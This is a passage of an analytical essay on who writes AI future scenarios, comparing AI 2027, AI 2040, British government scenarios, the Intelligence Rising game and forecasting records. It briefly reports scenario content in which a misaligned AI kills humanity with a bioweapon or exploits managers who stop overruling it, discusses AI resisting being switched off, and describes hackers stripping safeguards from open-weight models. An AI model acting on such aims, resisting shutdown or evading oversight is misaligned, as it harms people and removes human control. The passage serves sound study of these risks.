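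| Misuse of open-weight models | Little space for open-weight models | Research is public, but model weights are not | *Plateau*: hackers use a free model without its safeguards | *Open Frontier*: attacks outpace defences |
| State takeover of AI firms | China nationalises AI research | Missing, according to one reader | *Plateau*: governments regulate firms without taking them over | *Take-Off*: China nationalises its AI sector |
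| Mass unemployment | Some job losses and a protest | 8% of Americans in paid work by the mid-2030s | *Big AI*: one ending asks whether digital workers leave labour behind | *Transformation Economy* and *Take-Off*: only half of displaced workers find new jobs |
| Who decides | One company's leaders, American and Chinese officials, AI systems | The American and Chinese governments | *Plateau*: AI companies, investors, governments, hackers | Governments, AI companies, employers |
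| Who only bears the consequences | Almost everyone else | People who live on a dividend instead of wages | *Plateau*: small firms, local governments, older people | Junior staff, young people, "middle powers" such as Britain |

A scenario can include a failure mode without helping planners much to prepare for it. In *AI 2040*, hardly any Americans have a paid job by the mid-2030s, but the economy roughly doubles every year and everyone receives a Citizen's Dividend. According to a footnote that a reader quoted under the AI Futures Project's announcement, the average person's real wealth reaches about 200 times its starting level by the end of the decade. A minister who wants to know whether unemployment benefits would hold up can't learn much from a future in which money is no longer a problem.

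*AI 2027* gives more attention to power than to work. In one ending, according to the AI Futures Project's summary, AI waits until it has enough robots and then kills all humans with a bioweapon. In the other, researchers catch the misalignment and build a superintelligence that obeys senior company leaders and government officials, who then hold power over everyone else. The writers describe this ending as more hopeful. In the story, other governments, including India's, call for a pause but can't get one.

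The British scenarios cover ordinary life in the most detail. In them, junior staff can't find a first job, displaced workers take large pay cuts, and many young people come to depend on AI companions for friendship and romance. Job losses became one of the six main drivers only after peer reviewers commented on an earlier version, which had treated job losses as part of AI adoption. Outside comments can therefore widen a set of scenarios if the writers are still willing to change the drivers.

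### Mediocre software that everyone uses

The Government Office for Science gave each of its five scenarios a score from 1 to 5 on each driver.

| Scenario | Capability | Spread of access | Security | Adoption | Job losses | Global cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Slow Burn* | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| *Open Frontier* | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| *Augmented Growth* | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
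| *Transformation Economy* | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| *Take-Off* | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

Five scenarios can cover only a few of the possible combinations, but the scores show which are missing. No scenario combines heavy job losses with even moderate global cooperation. None combines the lowest capability score with an adoption score of 4 or 5, which would describe a country that relies heavily on AI that isn't very good.

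None of the five British scenarios describes a public service whose AI wrongs the people who depend on it, such as benefits software that refuses thousands of eligible people. Such a future is plausible because something like it has already happened. Australia's Robodebt scheme used simple automated calculations, without advanced AI, to demand money from hundreds of thousands of welfare recipients, many of whom owed nothing.

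The set's purpose explains part of this. Its writers left out any action by the British government so that officials could use the scenarios to test their own policies. The earlier British set did the same, according to the Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios Report*. A ministry's faulty software is hard to fit into a story in which that ministry does nothing. But the writers didn't apply the rule evenly. In two of the scenarios, AI has transformed public services for the better, with easier access to healthcare and more personal treatment, so the set could also have included ministries failing with AI.

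The writers may have judged such failures to be minor. They acknowledge that their drivers do not focus on social effects, that each story covers only the most pressing issues, and that officials may want to add more on inequality, loneliness and the quality of jobs. They also say they generally assumed that better AI would be used more widely because people would trust it more. They mention that very capable AI might spread slowly, but not that less capable AI might spread quickly.

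The group's makeup is also a possible explanation. Thirteen government bodies contributed to the workshops, including the Treasury and the ministries for health, education, defence and justice. The list does not include the Department for Work and Pensions, which runs most of Britain's benefits system. The 16 named outside experts work for universities, think tanks and companies, and none is listed as working for a trade union or a charity that advises claimants. Someone from the pensions department might have raised the problem, or might have preferred to discuss something that reflected better on the department. We would need the workshop records to know whether the group's makeup mattered.

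Departments that adapt the scenarios can fill gaps like this or create new ones. Britain's health department used three of the five and dropped the two in which AI progress slows. Its planners reasoned that the important question was how the health system would use advanced AI, not whether such AI would exist. This sensibly saved time, but it removed *Open Frontier*, the scenario in which criminals attack most freely, even though ransomware had disrupted hospitals across England in 2017. The department then interviewed clinicians, regulators, academics and people from the AI sector. It analysed patients' experience but does not list patients among those it consulted.

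### Intelligence Rising: what players imagined in 43 games

The most direct evidence on how a group's makeup affects the AI futures it imagines comes from Intelligence Rising, a tabletop exercise. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reports what three facilitators learned from 43 games totalling almost 200 hours between September 2020 and July 2024.

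Players form four teams. Two play the American and Chinese governments, and two play large technology companies such as Alphabet, Microsoft, Tencent or Baidu. Each turn represents about two years, and every team chooses up to two policies and decides which AI research to fund without knowing the other teams' choices. The facilitator then determines what happens, often with dice. Teams have a budget and three kinds of power: soft, hard and cyber. They advance along a fixed "technology tree" towards AI that would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did, and new products create problems that need to be dealt with.

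Five of the games took place at effective altruism conferences, with 20 to 60 players each. Existing groups arranged the other 38 for their members, usually with 8 to 12 players each.

| Kind of group | Games |
|---|---|
| University courses | 7 |
| Think tanks and NGOs | 7 |
| Other training courses | 6 |
| Student groups | 6 |
| AI companies | 4 |
| Academic groups | 3 |
| Insurance companies | 2 |
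| Other | 3 |

Groups heard about the game by word of mouth, so many were already interested in AI risk. Eight games took place entirely online. Of the other 35, 21 were in Britain, seven in the United States, six elsewhere in Europe and one in Singapore. In at least ten games, most of the players worked in AI development or governance, and in another 15 most were training to do so. At most four games had no players from either group.

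These players kept producing similar stories. Companies raced one another and told governments that safety was important, but neglected it themselves. American companies sided with Washington and Chinese companies with Beijing. Spies stole research in nearly every game. The losing side often attacked to stop the other from finishing first, and in a few games somebody used nuclear weapons. Agreements to slow down were rare, and at least one team usually broke them in secret.

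Some of these results came from the game's rules. The designers intended companies to get ahead of governments unless governments acted early, so we learn little from the fact that governments fell behind. Rival blocs were also to be expected with only two countries and two companies. Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe the game as implicitly zero-sum, meaning one team's gain tends to be another's loss.

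The roles may also have mattered more than the players' own beliefs. Many players knew and cared about AI safety, but no team that was ready to deploy the most advanced AI chose to wait because of an immediate safety concern, although the facilitator explicitly offered that choice in almost every game. Players who probably favoured caution themselves acted like a company in a race when they played one. If this also happens in other exercises, an organiser who changes the participants but keeps the same four roles may get much the same stories.

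Players' backgrounds still seemed to affect what they noticed. People with technical training concentrated on AI's abilities and research breakthroughs, and people from policy or business talked more about regulation and markets. This fits the idea that specialists look for the drivers of change they know, but the pattern is the facilitators' impression. They did not count what each kind of player said, and nobody assigned players to games at random.

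In the first turns of a game, especially before ChatGPT came out, players tended to worry about privacy, false information and biased algorithms. Later in the game they turned to catastrophes. The facilitators regard this as a sign that the game broadened players' view of AI risk, and it probably did for anyone who had never considered a catastrophe. But each team has only two policies a turn, so a government that uses both to prevent a war can't also deal with a biased algorithm, even if the algorithm is still refusing people's claims.

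Players often refused to believe that a single company could become rich enough to "capture the future". The facilitators were unsure whether this was good judgement about markets or a failure of imagination, and pointed out that the East India Company dominated much of its world in the 1700s. People writing alone don't have to convince a sceptical group before they continue the story, and the written scenarios cover this possibility better. Each of the four sets either describes an extreme concentration of power or is designed to prevent one.

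#### Playing China, and leaving out everyone else

Most players in the games came from Europe and the United States, and they were more comfortable playing Western governments and companies than Chinese ones. Even Americans found it hard to switch from playing a Democratic president to a Republican one. Yet the facilitators report that China's team usually acted more consistently and responsibly than America's. They also say the games made them more willing to accept China winning an AI race if an agreement protected Western countries' independence.

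The games show how mainly Western players, many of them worried about AI, thought China's government would behave, not how it actually would. Wack had warned Shell's managers against this kind of projection. The facilitators themselves note that a confident portrayal isn't necessarily accurate.

In early, less structured versions of the game, the designers included teams that neither developed advanced AI nor governed its developers. They dropped these teams after finding that they had little to do and seldom changed the outcome, whereas most omissions in scenarios are not tested first.

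The test only showed that these teams had little influence on who won the race. It didn't measure how much they had to lose. In the current game, the unemployed appear mainly when the facilitator rolls dice for an American election and considers any unrest over lost jobs. A team of workers might never stop a company from automating their work, but the government team would have had to explain to them directly what it planned to do for them.

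Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge several weaknesses in their study. The three facilitators helped design the game, ran it and wrote the paper. They are similar in age, gender and academic affiliation, and they found new facilitators through their own professional networks. They filled in a report form after only 17 of the 43 games, so much of the evidence comes from memory. They also shared lessons between games, so their impressions are not independent. The players tended to be young, educated and fairly well off. Gruetzemacher and colleagues would like other teams to run such games elsewhere and compare the results.

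### The rest of the world

Governments and companies in the United States and China make most of the important decisions in these scenarios, though only about a fifth of the world's people live in those two countries. People in poorer countries play little part in the scenarios. The five British narratives do not name a single country in Africa, Latin America or South Asia. In *Open Frontier*, Chinese AI becomes the standard choice in most places outside the United States and Europe, and China gains influence over the countries that depend on it. The story then returns to Western governments and their difficulties with Chinese systems. It doesn't show what would happen to, say, a clinic in one of the dependent countries if its AI supplier raised prices or withdrew.

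Two scenarios are partial exceptions. In the Centre for Future Generations' *Plateau* scenario, small models that suit particular languages and cultures flourish because progress at the largest companies has stalled. *AI 2040* would spread power "across more companies and countries", as Axios' *First look* (2026) puts it. People outside the leading countries gain something in both, though in *AI 2040* much of this comes from a deal between the United States and China.

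The purpose of the scenarios is a good explanation for much of this gap. The British set is mainly meant to test British policy, and the Centre for Future Generations focuses especially on Europe's economic security. A British transport official has no obvious reason to read about Nigeria. But the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office, which handles British aid, also took part in the workshops. An aid official could use a scenario about an African health system that depends on a foreign AI company, and the set doesn't contain one. The Government Office for Science also hopes other governments will find the scenarios useful.

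Poorer countries' lack of influence over AI is a weak reason to leave them out of scenarios when the question is whom to protect. Bangladesh has little influence on the world's emissions, for example, but a study of floods should still include it. Scenario writers might defend the omission by saying that poorer countries won't determine how AI develops. The Intelligence Rising designers reached roughly this conclusion about all outsiders, and they had a strong argument about who has power, which was that a few companies and states control the chips, the money and the researchers.

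The makeup of the groups could also explain the gap. All but one of the in-person Intelligence Rising games took place in Europe or the United States, and none of the organisations listed for the British scenarios' outside experts is based in Africa, Asia or Latin America. But the scenarios' purpose, the writers' reasoning and the writers' makeup would all lead to the same omission, so we can't tell from the scenarios alone how much each contributed. A better test would be to give a group in Nairobi the British government's question about AI in Britain in 2030. If that group also left out poorer countries, the question would be the more likely cause.

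### Free models and the order of events

*AI 2027* gives open-weight models little space. In the scenario, several competing models, including one with open weights, match the leading company's older system in early 2026. Kokotajlo and colleagues mention this in a single sentence. The leading company responds by releasing a better model, and the race that follows is between the most advanced private systems.

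Scott Alexander, one of the writers, explains why in Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*. He argues that AI will probably master hacking before it masters bioweapons. Governments would then face intense pressure to step in, and would restrict open models unless developers could guarantee that nobody can train them to hack. Some rules may therefore already exist by the time AI can help make a bioweapon. He leaves open whether an early terrorist could get lucky with a weaker model.

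This argument depends on governments acting in time. The Centre for Future Generations wrote an ending to *Plateau* in which they don't:

1. In late 2027, an American company releases a powerful open-weight model with new safeguards against misuse.
2. Campaigners ask for regulation, but European governments have come to rely on open models for public services and sensitive data, so they leave them alone.
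3. Researchers break the safeguards in December, and altered copies spread online.
4. Criminals and lone hackers attack on a huge scale, and retailers, delivery networks and local governments suffer most.
5. Governments eventually ban the open publication of very large models, but nobody can recall the copies already in circulation.

The disagreement is therefore mostly about how quickly governments respond to hacking, and *AI 2027*'s lack of attention to free models looks like a reasoned judgement. The makeup of its writing group explains it less well, because Kokotajlo and Lifland also advised on the Centre's scenarios, which describe the danger in detail. British officials covered the danger even earlier, in their previous set of scenarios. According to the law firm Burges Salmon, the first of these centred on the release of capable but unpredictable open-source models.

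A scenario's purpose also affects what it leaves out. *AI 2027* is a best guess about what will happen, so it has to leave out less likely paths. If its writers thought a disaster with free models had a 15% chance, they would be right to omit it. But a government that could prevent the damage completely should still prepare if the damage would cost more than about seven times as much as the preparation (1/0.15 ≈ 6.7). The omission is a fault only if officials treat *AI 2027* as a full set of scenarios.

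Intelligence Rising represents start-ups and companies with open models poorly, as its designers acknowledge. This gap has a more practical cause, since they built the game in 2020 around a few large companies.

### Governments that take over AI companies

The reader who doubted that American politicians would come to think like AI safety researchers also complained, under the AI Futures Project's announcement, that the American government never simply takes over the AI companies in *AI 2040*. Politicians would have a strong motive, since much of the public dislikes these companies and a takeover is easy to explain in a campaign. They would also have legal tools such as the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry for national security. And a president who believed superintelligence was dangerous enough to need a treaty with China would be unlikely to leave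 it in private hands.

The *AI 2027* team had considered full nationalisation of American AI companies and thought it unlikely, so ignorance can't explain the omission. In the scenario, China begins to nationalise its AI research in 2026, and in one ending the United States combines its leading projects. Alexander had also written that the team expected governments to treat American companies more like uranium miners, as private businesses under close supervision, than to nationalise them fully.

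But *AI 2040* is a plan, which Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* describes as "a wish list, a positive vision", and a plan can include an unlikely step if it would help. In Intelligence Rising, nationalisation together with international agreements gave teams their best chance of developing advanced AI safely. This is weak evidence, because the result came from players' choices and dice rolls, and the facilitators made American teams pass extra tests before they could nationalise anything. Still, it is a reason to discuss nationalisation in the plan, even if the writers would reject it.

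They might reject government ownership of every leading AI system because it would concentrate a great deal of power in the government. In their summary of an interview with Kokotajlo, Rodriguez and Cox list avoiding a concentration of "unprecedented power in a few hands" among the plan's aims. Someone who trusts elected governments more than companies could reach the opposite conclusion. If an omission rests on a value judgement like this, a more politically varied group might well have argued about it for longer.

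### Slow failures

Some people who worry about AI takeover also described slower disasters early on. Paul Christiano, then a safety researcher at OpenAI, published *What failure looks like* on LessWrong in 2019. In the first of its two stories, society relies more and more on systems that optimize for what is easy to measure, such as fewer reported crimes rather than fewer crimes. People lose the ability to correct these systems so gradually that nobody can say when it happened.

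In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, David Krueger and colleagues argue that governments and companies serve people partly because they need people's work, taxes and cooperation. If AI comes to provide these, in their view, citizens lose their leverage, even if every system does what its owner wants. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh separates "decisive" catastrophes, which happen suddenly, from "accumulative" ones, in which harms such as manipulation, surveillance and lost trust build up until society can no longer withstand a shock.

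This counts against the claim that the AI safety community can't imagine slow failures. When *AI 2027* appeared, Christiano's essay had been up for six years on a forum that these scenario writers use, so they almost certainly knew the idea. A simpler explanation for the idea's small part in the story is their forecast that superintelligence will arrive within about three years, which leaves little time for anything to happen gradually. The month-by-month format may also have contributed, because a theft or a treaty makes a better entry for a single month than a slight fall in the number of people who question a computer's advice.

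The British scenarios run to 2030, with a short outlook to 2040, and have more room for slow change. In *Transformation Economy*, managers keep the final say on important decisions but overrule AI less and less. In *Take-Off*, they approve nearly everything, including advice they struggle to understand, which gives a misaligned system more freedom to pursue its own aims. Advisers to the British scenarios included people from several organisations that work on catastrophic AI risk, so involving such people does not seem to stop a group from including slow failures.

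However, writers who describe slow failures often treat humanity as a single group that loses influence, though some people would lose it much sooner than others. A company director can hire a lawyer to challenge an automated decision, while a benefit claimant may have only a phone number that nobody answers. Kasirzadeh's account comes closest to including the claimant, because it counts violations of individual rights among the harms that build up. Officials could at least use the British scenarios for planning. If staff overrule AI less and less, a ministry could ask whether its appeals office would still employ anyone who knows enough about benefits to tell when the software is wrong.

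## Does a small expert community foresee AI better than a broad one?

People who follow AI closely may know more than others about where it is going. If so, giving some of their seats to nurses, economists or benefits advisers could make a group's scenarios worse, because the newcomers might spend the day on futures in which AI stalls. Past forecasts offer a way to check this objection.

### Who expected the progress of the last few years?

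In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, compared 18 months of AI forecasts with events. He found that almost everyone had expected too little progress. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world politics, and the general public were furthest off. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred. Only AI company leaders were mostly too optimistic, and only slightly. Someone who assumed that whatever these leaders promised within six months would take six to 18 months would have predicted well.

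Todd's own forecasts were bolder than most but still underestimated AI progress. In August 2025, Todd predicted that AI would solve 32% of FrontierMath, a collection of extremely hard maths problems, by the end of 2026. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

But "AI expert" covers people with very different forecasting records. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading conferences. Their median date for AI solving an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems, famous math problems that each carry a $1 million prize, was about 2054. By Todd's account, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. A government that had asked typical AI researchers to help write scenarios for 2035 would probably have left this possibility out.

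Forecasters with views common in the AI safety community did much better, at least at predicting results on tests of AI ability. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* examines the answers of 421 people surveyed around the start of that year. Three-quarters of them saw more than a 10% chance that machines able to do every job would lead to something like human extinction. About 73% had some professional or academic experience of AI, and most of those had five years or less.

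| Question about the end of 2025 | Level when the survey opened | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (hard maths problems) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks; human experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
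| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's main problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

A new OpenAI model raised the FrontierMath score to 24% while the survey was still open, which helped some respondents. Even so, the survey's median forecast for the end of 2025 was almost exactly right, and higher than Todd's forecast for a year later. This is good evidence for the objection, because a small, fairly junior group with an unusual outlook predicted AI's abilities better than a large sample of published researchers, although the two surveys asked different questions.

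An older contest, the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, allows a more direct comparison between groups. It asked 169 superforecasters and experts on threats such as AI, pandemics and nuclear war to answer 172 questions and try to change one another's minds. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the 38 questions that now have answers. On four tests of AI progress, the experts had given the actual results an average probability of 24.6%, and the superforecasters 9.7%. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The experts had given this an 8.6% chance, and the superforecasters 2.3%.

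Across all 38 questions, though, the two groups were about equally accurate. The experts did worse on green technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. The experts also overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air by a factor of 60, and the superforecasters by a factor of 32.

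Another explanation for the experts' lead on AI is that specialists may tend to expect fast progress in their own field, as Tichy found among the Austrian panellists, and AI happened to progress quickly. The same optimism proved wrong in earlier decades. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of AI's founders, predicted that machines would be able to do any work a person can do within 20 years. Muehlhauser (2016) studied past AI forecasts partly because of the view that the field had repeatedly overhyped itself. Scoring more questions from the same 18 months doesn't settle which explanation is right, because the speed of AI progress affects the answers to nearly all of them.

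### *AI 2027* against the calendar

*AI 2027* dated its predictions, so its writers, who come mainly from AI and forecasting, can compare them with events. In February 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* estimated that progress on measurable predictions was about 65% as fast as in the scenario. The writers had expected AI to score 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best score was 74.5%. OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the scenario's $18 billion.

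In August the AI Futures Project raised its estimate of actual progress to between 70% and 90% of the scenario's pace, after removing some older predictions from the calculation. At 75%, an event that the scenario places two years after publication would happen after two years and eight months. This is an impressive result for a month-by-month account of a technology that most experts misjudged.

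However, the writers graded their own predictions, and the average combines very different results. The blog Second Thoughts objected that the 65% mostly reflected things like benchmark scores and data centre construction. The writers themselves estimated that AI's contribution to the speed of AI research was only 17% of what they had predicted for that point. This matters because the rest of the story depends on AI speeding up its own development.

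METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimated in autumn 2026 that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it used to, and guessed that AI was responsible for most of the increase. From this, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was multiplying the pace of progress by 1.7, a level reached five months earlier than in *AI 2027*. Less than three months before, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of this below 4%. Within a year, the team's estimate of progress had moved from well behind its scenario to ahead of it.

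Lifland and colleagues now see a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to do all white-collar work before 2028. Many other people who study the question expect this to take far longer. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), panellists estimated when AI would outperform 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, assuming it does so this century. The median estimate was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters. The two milestones differ slightly, but not enough to explain a gap of two decades.

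Much of the disagreement is about what happens after AI can do AI research. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, points out that the AI safety community treats the next step, to AI that beats top experts at virtually everything, as one more problem for automated researchers to solve. People who expect a long wait think this step also requires things like data from other fields, which are slow to collect. METR's estimate doesn't settle who is right about this step, because it concerns only AI research. The good record of *AI 2027* so far doesn't settle it either, because events have not yet reached the part of the scenario where the safety community's assumption matters.

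### Do the arguments cause the worry?

Perhaps the AI safety community worries more than other people because it has read more about the dangers. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at a leading AI conference, and received 111 responses. About two-thirds of respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% in AI safety.

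Many respondents knew little of the safety literature, and some 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. This is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all have reason to seek certain things, such as avoiding being switched off. Respondents who knew the idea better were less likely to think that others overstate catastrophic risks, but the relationship was weak, with a correlation of −0.23 that accounts for about 5% of the variation in opinion. The gap was larger for "scalable oversight", which means keeping control of AI systems that have become more capable than people. Of those who knew this concept well, 15% agreed that "we can always just turn off" badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of the rest.

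Field suggests that some scepticism may come from unfamiliarity. Somebody who has never considered that a machine might resist being switched off will find an off switch reassuring. If so, the community's concern comes from its knowledge, and a scenario group that replaced its members with people who haven't read the arguments would understand the dangers less well.

But people who are already worried may also be more likely to seek out the arguments. Similarly, people who can explain what a rising sign is probably believe in astrology more often than people who can't, but we don't take that as evidence for astrology. Field's recruitment method could also produce a correlation between knowing the vocabulary and being concerned. Most of the safety researchers came from an AI safety fellowship, so they were bound to know the vocabulary and very likely to be concerned, whichever came first.

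Field also ran a small experiment in which each respondent read one of four passages, chosen at random. Three warned of dangers from technology, and the fourth was a magazine article about AI that didn't mention human extinction. Opinions moved slightly towards concern, but not by enough to rule out chance. This is weak evidence against the idea that knowledge causes concern. However, only 87 people reached the last part of the survey, so each passage had about 22 readers, and people learn far less from a few minutes with an extract than from years of study.

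The survey also weakens the claim that people close to AI know best, because it shows that they disagree. On a five-point scale, industry respondents rated the statement that people overstate catastrophic risks 3.57 on average, while safety researchers rated it 1.57. If the criterion were daily work with the technology, an organiser would recruit engineers who aren't especially worried.

The safety researchers leaned towards the view that existing methods could produce AI better at research than the best human scientists, while academics and engineers leaned against it. AI has since solved hundreds of open maths problems, which makes the safety researchers' position on this question look much stronger.

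### Why varied errors cancel and shared errors don't

Even if specialists are individually better forecasters, a varied crowd could still be more accurate as a group. Let n people forecast a quantity whose true value is θ. Call their forecasts x₁ to xₙ and the average forecast c. Then:

(c − θ)² = (1/n) Σ(xᵢ − θ)² − (1/n) Σ(xᵢ − c)²

The crowd's squared error equals the average squared error of its members minus the variance of their forecasts. This follows from writing each person's error, xᵢ − θ, as (xᵢ − c) + (c − θ), squaring it, and averaging over everyone. The cross term disappears because the differences from the average forecast, xᵢ − c, add up to zero.

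The table applies this to three small crowds when the true value is 10.

| Forecasts | Crowd's average | Average individual squared error | Variance | Crowd's squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11, 12, 13 | 12 | 4.67 | 0.67 | 4 |
| 4, 10, 18 | 10.67 | 33.33 | 32.89 | 0.44 |
| 11, 15, 19 | 15 | 35.67 | 10.67 | 25 |

The people who said 4, 10 and 18 are much worse forecasters on average than those who said 11, 12 and 13, but the average of their guesses is much better because their errors nearly cancel out. The crowd of 11, 15 and 19 is also more varied than the crowd of 11, 12 and 13, but its average is far worse because every guess is too high, so the errors can't cancel. Greater variety usually comes with larger individual errors, so inviting different people helps only if it increases the variance in the formula by more than it increases those errors.

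An organiser can work out when adding one more person would improve a group's average forecast. If the average of n forecasts is too high by m, a newcomer whose forecast is also too high improves it only if they are off by less than m. A newcomer whose forecast is too low improves it if they are off by less than (2n + 1) × m. In the first crowd, three forecasts average 12 when the true answer is 10. Adding a fourth person who says 3 brings the average down to 9.75, even though that person is further from 10 than anyone else in the group.

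On AI progress, the broad groups' errors mostly didn't offset the experts' errors. Superforecasters, the public and AI experts all expected slower progress than occurred, and mixing their forecasts would have moved the experts' forecasts further from the truth. For the Olympiad gold medal, giving the tournament's two groups equal weight produces an average probability of about 5.5%. The squared error of that average is 0.89, worse than the 0.84 for the experts alone.

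Pooling did help across the tournament as a whole. The Forecasting Research Institute found that the median of all forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. An organiser who doesn't yet know which way the specialists are wrong therefore has some reason to include outsiders. That reason is stronger when the specialists share an assumption that outsiders dispute, such as the one Tadepalli describes, because any errors the outsiders make are then more likely to be in a different direction.

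### Hong and Page's theorem

Lu Hong and Scott Page made a stronger claim for diversity in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (2004). Their theorem is about searching for the best solution to a problem rather than averaging estimates. In their model, each person starts from some solution and moves only to better ones. When one person gets stuck, another tries to improve on the result.

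Imagine four plans, A to D, worth 10, 20, 30 and 40 points. The engineer can improve A and B but gets stuck at C. The welfare worker can see how to get from C to D but can't improve A or B.

| Starting plan | Engineer alone | Welfare worker alone | Two identical engineers | Engineer and welfare worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (10) | 30 | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| B (20) | 30 | 20 | 30 | 40 |
| C (30) | 30 | 40 | 30 | 40 |
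| D (40) | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Average | 32.5 | 27.5 | 32.5 | 40 |

The engineer is a better problem solver than the welfare worker, but adding a second engineer to the first doesn't help, while adding the welfare worker leads the pair to the best plan every time. Hong and Page prove a general version of this. They assume that no individual always finds the best solution, that one type of person is best on average, and that somebody in the population can improve any solution short of the best. A large enough random group will then almost certainly include everyone it needs to reach the best solution. If an organiser instead picks the top performers from a huge crowd, they will all be the same best type and get stuck in the same places.

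In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), the mathematician Abigail Thompson argued that the theorem's mathematical content is trivial and that it can't support conclusions about real groups of people. The result follows almost entirely from the assumptions, which guarantee that for any imperfect solution, someone in the population can improve it, and that the "best" group consists of clones. Hong and Page had also run computer simulations in which random groups did better, but Thompson thought these showed the advantages of randomness in a search, which programmers already knew about, rather than those of human diversity.

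Her objection seems right for scenario groups. Real specialists differ from one another. In early 2026, for example, two *AI 2027* writers gave median dates for fully automated coding that were years apart. An organiser cannot be sure that a random outsider can improve a plan on which the specialists are stuck. The theorem also assumes that everyone recognises a better solution as soon as somebody proposes it, but the students in the hidden-profile experiments often failed to do this even when their group had the facts. It is still possible, as in the table, that a person who does worse alone is the more useful addition to a group.

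### From predicting abilities to imagining consequences

The specialists have been best at forecasting what AI can do, and their record on its effects is more mixed. The 421 forecasters in Epoch AI's study came close on most benchmarks, but expected about half the revenue that AI companies went on to earn and three times as much public concern as there was. Epoch AI suggests this is partly because good data on AI's effects in the world is scarce.

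The *AI 2027* team's scenarios show a similar difference. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario got nearly everything right, but the rise in AI-written propaganda he expected did not appear. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project named public attention to AI as the biggest error in *AI 2027*, though it wondered whether it had chosen a poor measure. The scenario also had China's government merging the country's AI projects by mid-2026, which had not happened.

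Forecasters were right about some consequences. Most expected AI to have had little effect on employment and economic output by now, and Todd reports that they were right. But the broad groups expected this as well, so this success is no reason to prefer the specialists.

Accuracy about the near future may also be a poor guide to who is right about disasters. In the persuasion tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on the 38 questions and their beliefs about the long-run risks to humanity.

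Knowing what AI can do helps with some kinds of coverage. Planners who think AI is decades away from solving hard problems won't write a scenario in which it replaces most analysts by 2030, however many analysts are in the room. For futures like this, the specialists' accuracy is a strong reason to listen to them. But benefits software can wrongly refuse claims without any advanced AI, so someone who was wrong about every benchmark in the table could still describe that failure in detail. Perfect forecasts of AI progress would not make the ten engineers in the earlier arithmetic any more likely to know about it.

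Like the Delphi studies, a forecasting contest can't reveal such a gap, because people answer only the questions they are given. Of the 11 questions in the survey of 421 forecasters, five were about benchmarks, four about OpenAI's ratings of dangerous abilities, one about revenue and one about public concern. None was about jobs, wages or public services, so a person could have answered them all correctly without thinking about people who claim benefits.

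Nobody appears to have checked whether people who predict AI's abilities well can also think of more of its consequences. The Forecasting Research Institute is well placed to test this because its panel already includes experts, superforecasters and members of the public. It could ask each panelist to list ways AI might harm people by 2035. Judges who don't know the panelists' accuracy scores could then count the distinct, plausible items on each list, and the institute could compare the counts with the scores. If the most accurate forecasters also wrote the fullest lists, the case for leaving scenarios to specialists would be much stronger.

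## What changes when other people write the scenarios?

Several research teams have asked people who don't work on AI to imagine its future. This is participatory foresight, in which non-specialists help write or judge scenarios. Unlike participants in a Delphi study or a forecasting contest, people writing a scenario from scratch can raise harms that the organisers haven't thought of.

### Collecting a hundred short scenarios

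Kieslich, Diakopoulos and Helberger (2023), in *Anticipating Impacts*, asked residents of the European Union how generative AI, which produces text, images, sound and video, could damage the news within five years. They worked in these steps:

1. They recruited 52 people for each of three groups through Prolific, a website that pays people to take surveys. The groups were news consumers, content creators such as journalists and copywriters, and technology developers. Each group included people from richer and poorer member states.
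2. Everyone read a description of what generative AI can do, where it fails and how it is changing.
3. The instructions asked for a story of about 300 words with a setting, characters and events that lead to some harm. Consumers had to make their main character a consumer, creators a creator, and developers a developer.
4. People typed their stories in English or their own language. The survey blocked pasting to discourage them from handing in a chatbot's work, and the best tenth of the stories earned a bonus.
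5. The researchers threw out 20 stories that were off the subject and 17 that a chatbot had probably written, which left 119.
6. Two researchers separately labelled the harms in 30 stories and agreed on a set of labels. One of them then labelled the rest, and the team compared the three groups.

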